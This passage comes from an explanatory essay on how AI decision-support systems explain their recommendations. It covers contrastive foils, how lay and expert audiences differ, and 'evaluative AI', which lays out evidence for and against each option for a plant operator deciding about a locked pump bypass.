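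The choice of foil may also affect learning. Besch and Gerstenberg describe a 2017 study by Chin-Parker and Cantelon in which people explained why items belonged to a category. Their explanations implicitly referred to another category, which affected how well they learned the categories and applied them to new cases. If the same is true of operators, explanations that keep comparing a shutdown with the bypass may teach them much more about the bypass than about the other options.

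Most of the participants were also lay people. *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots* (Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues, 2017) compares earlier studies in which experts preferred explanations that gave an agent's goals, while lay people preferred ones that gave its beliefs. This matters here because Winikoff's filter removes any goal that the action and the foil share, and all six of his contrastive explanations gave only beliefs. An experienced operator might want the goals included, or might find them too obvious to mention. According to Buçinca and colleagues, clinicians have said they would prefer explanations that compare a system's suggestion with the usual standard of care, but a stated preference doesn't show that these explanations would improve treatment.

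Short tasks make it hard to know whether an effect will last. The exercise experiment took about a quarter of an hour, judging by what participants earned, and tested them immediately afterwards, so it can't show whether they would remember the difference between pilates and resistance training a month later. The children's study lasted much longer, but it measured how often the children followed suggestions, not what they understood.

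Questionnaires and tests measure different things, as both the insulin and exercise experiments showed. A designer who chose the explanation people said they preferred would probably have rejected the combination that worked best in the highway study.

### Evidence for and against each option

All the advisers above made a recommendation, and most of their explanations supported it. Miller has proposed an alternative called evaluative AI, in which the system presents evidence for and against each option and leaves the decision to the person. Buçinca and colleagues describe a version in which people first make a provisional decision, then see the system's criticism of it.

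Applied to the pump, the interface would start with the evidence for and against each action, rather than with "shut the pump". It would show that opening the bypass would lower the pressure and keep the line running, but that someone recorded a maintenance lock on the bypass at 8:10. It would also show that shutting the pump would lower the pressure without moving the bypass, but would stop production. An operator who had watched the technician remove the lock could see at once which piece of evidence was wrong.

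Some evidence supports this approach. Buçinca and colleagues mention a study of an interface that let people test hypotheses and see which evidence supported or contradicted each one. People seemed to find this more pleasant than receiving a fixed criticism after they had decided, but that result concerns their experience, not the quality of their decisions. A study of fact-checking with language models is more relevant to errors. People relied less on the model's incorrect verdicts when they saw both reasons a claim might be true and reasons it might be false.

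Choosing an action is harder for operators than deciding whether a claim is true, because they may have many options and little time. During an alarm, a list of arguments for each option could be worse than a clear recommendation. A list could also make a safety rule look like one consideration among many, as if saving enough production time could justify opening a locked bypass. The interface should therefore treat the lock as a fixed limit and give the full comparison only for open choices, such as which of two safe times to stop the line for maintenance.
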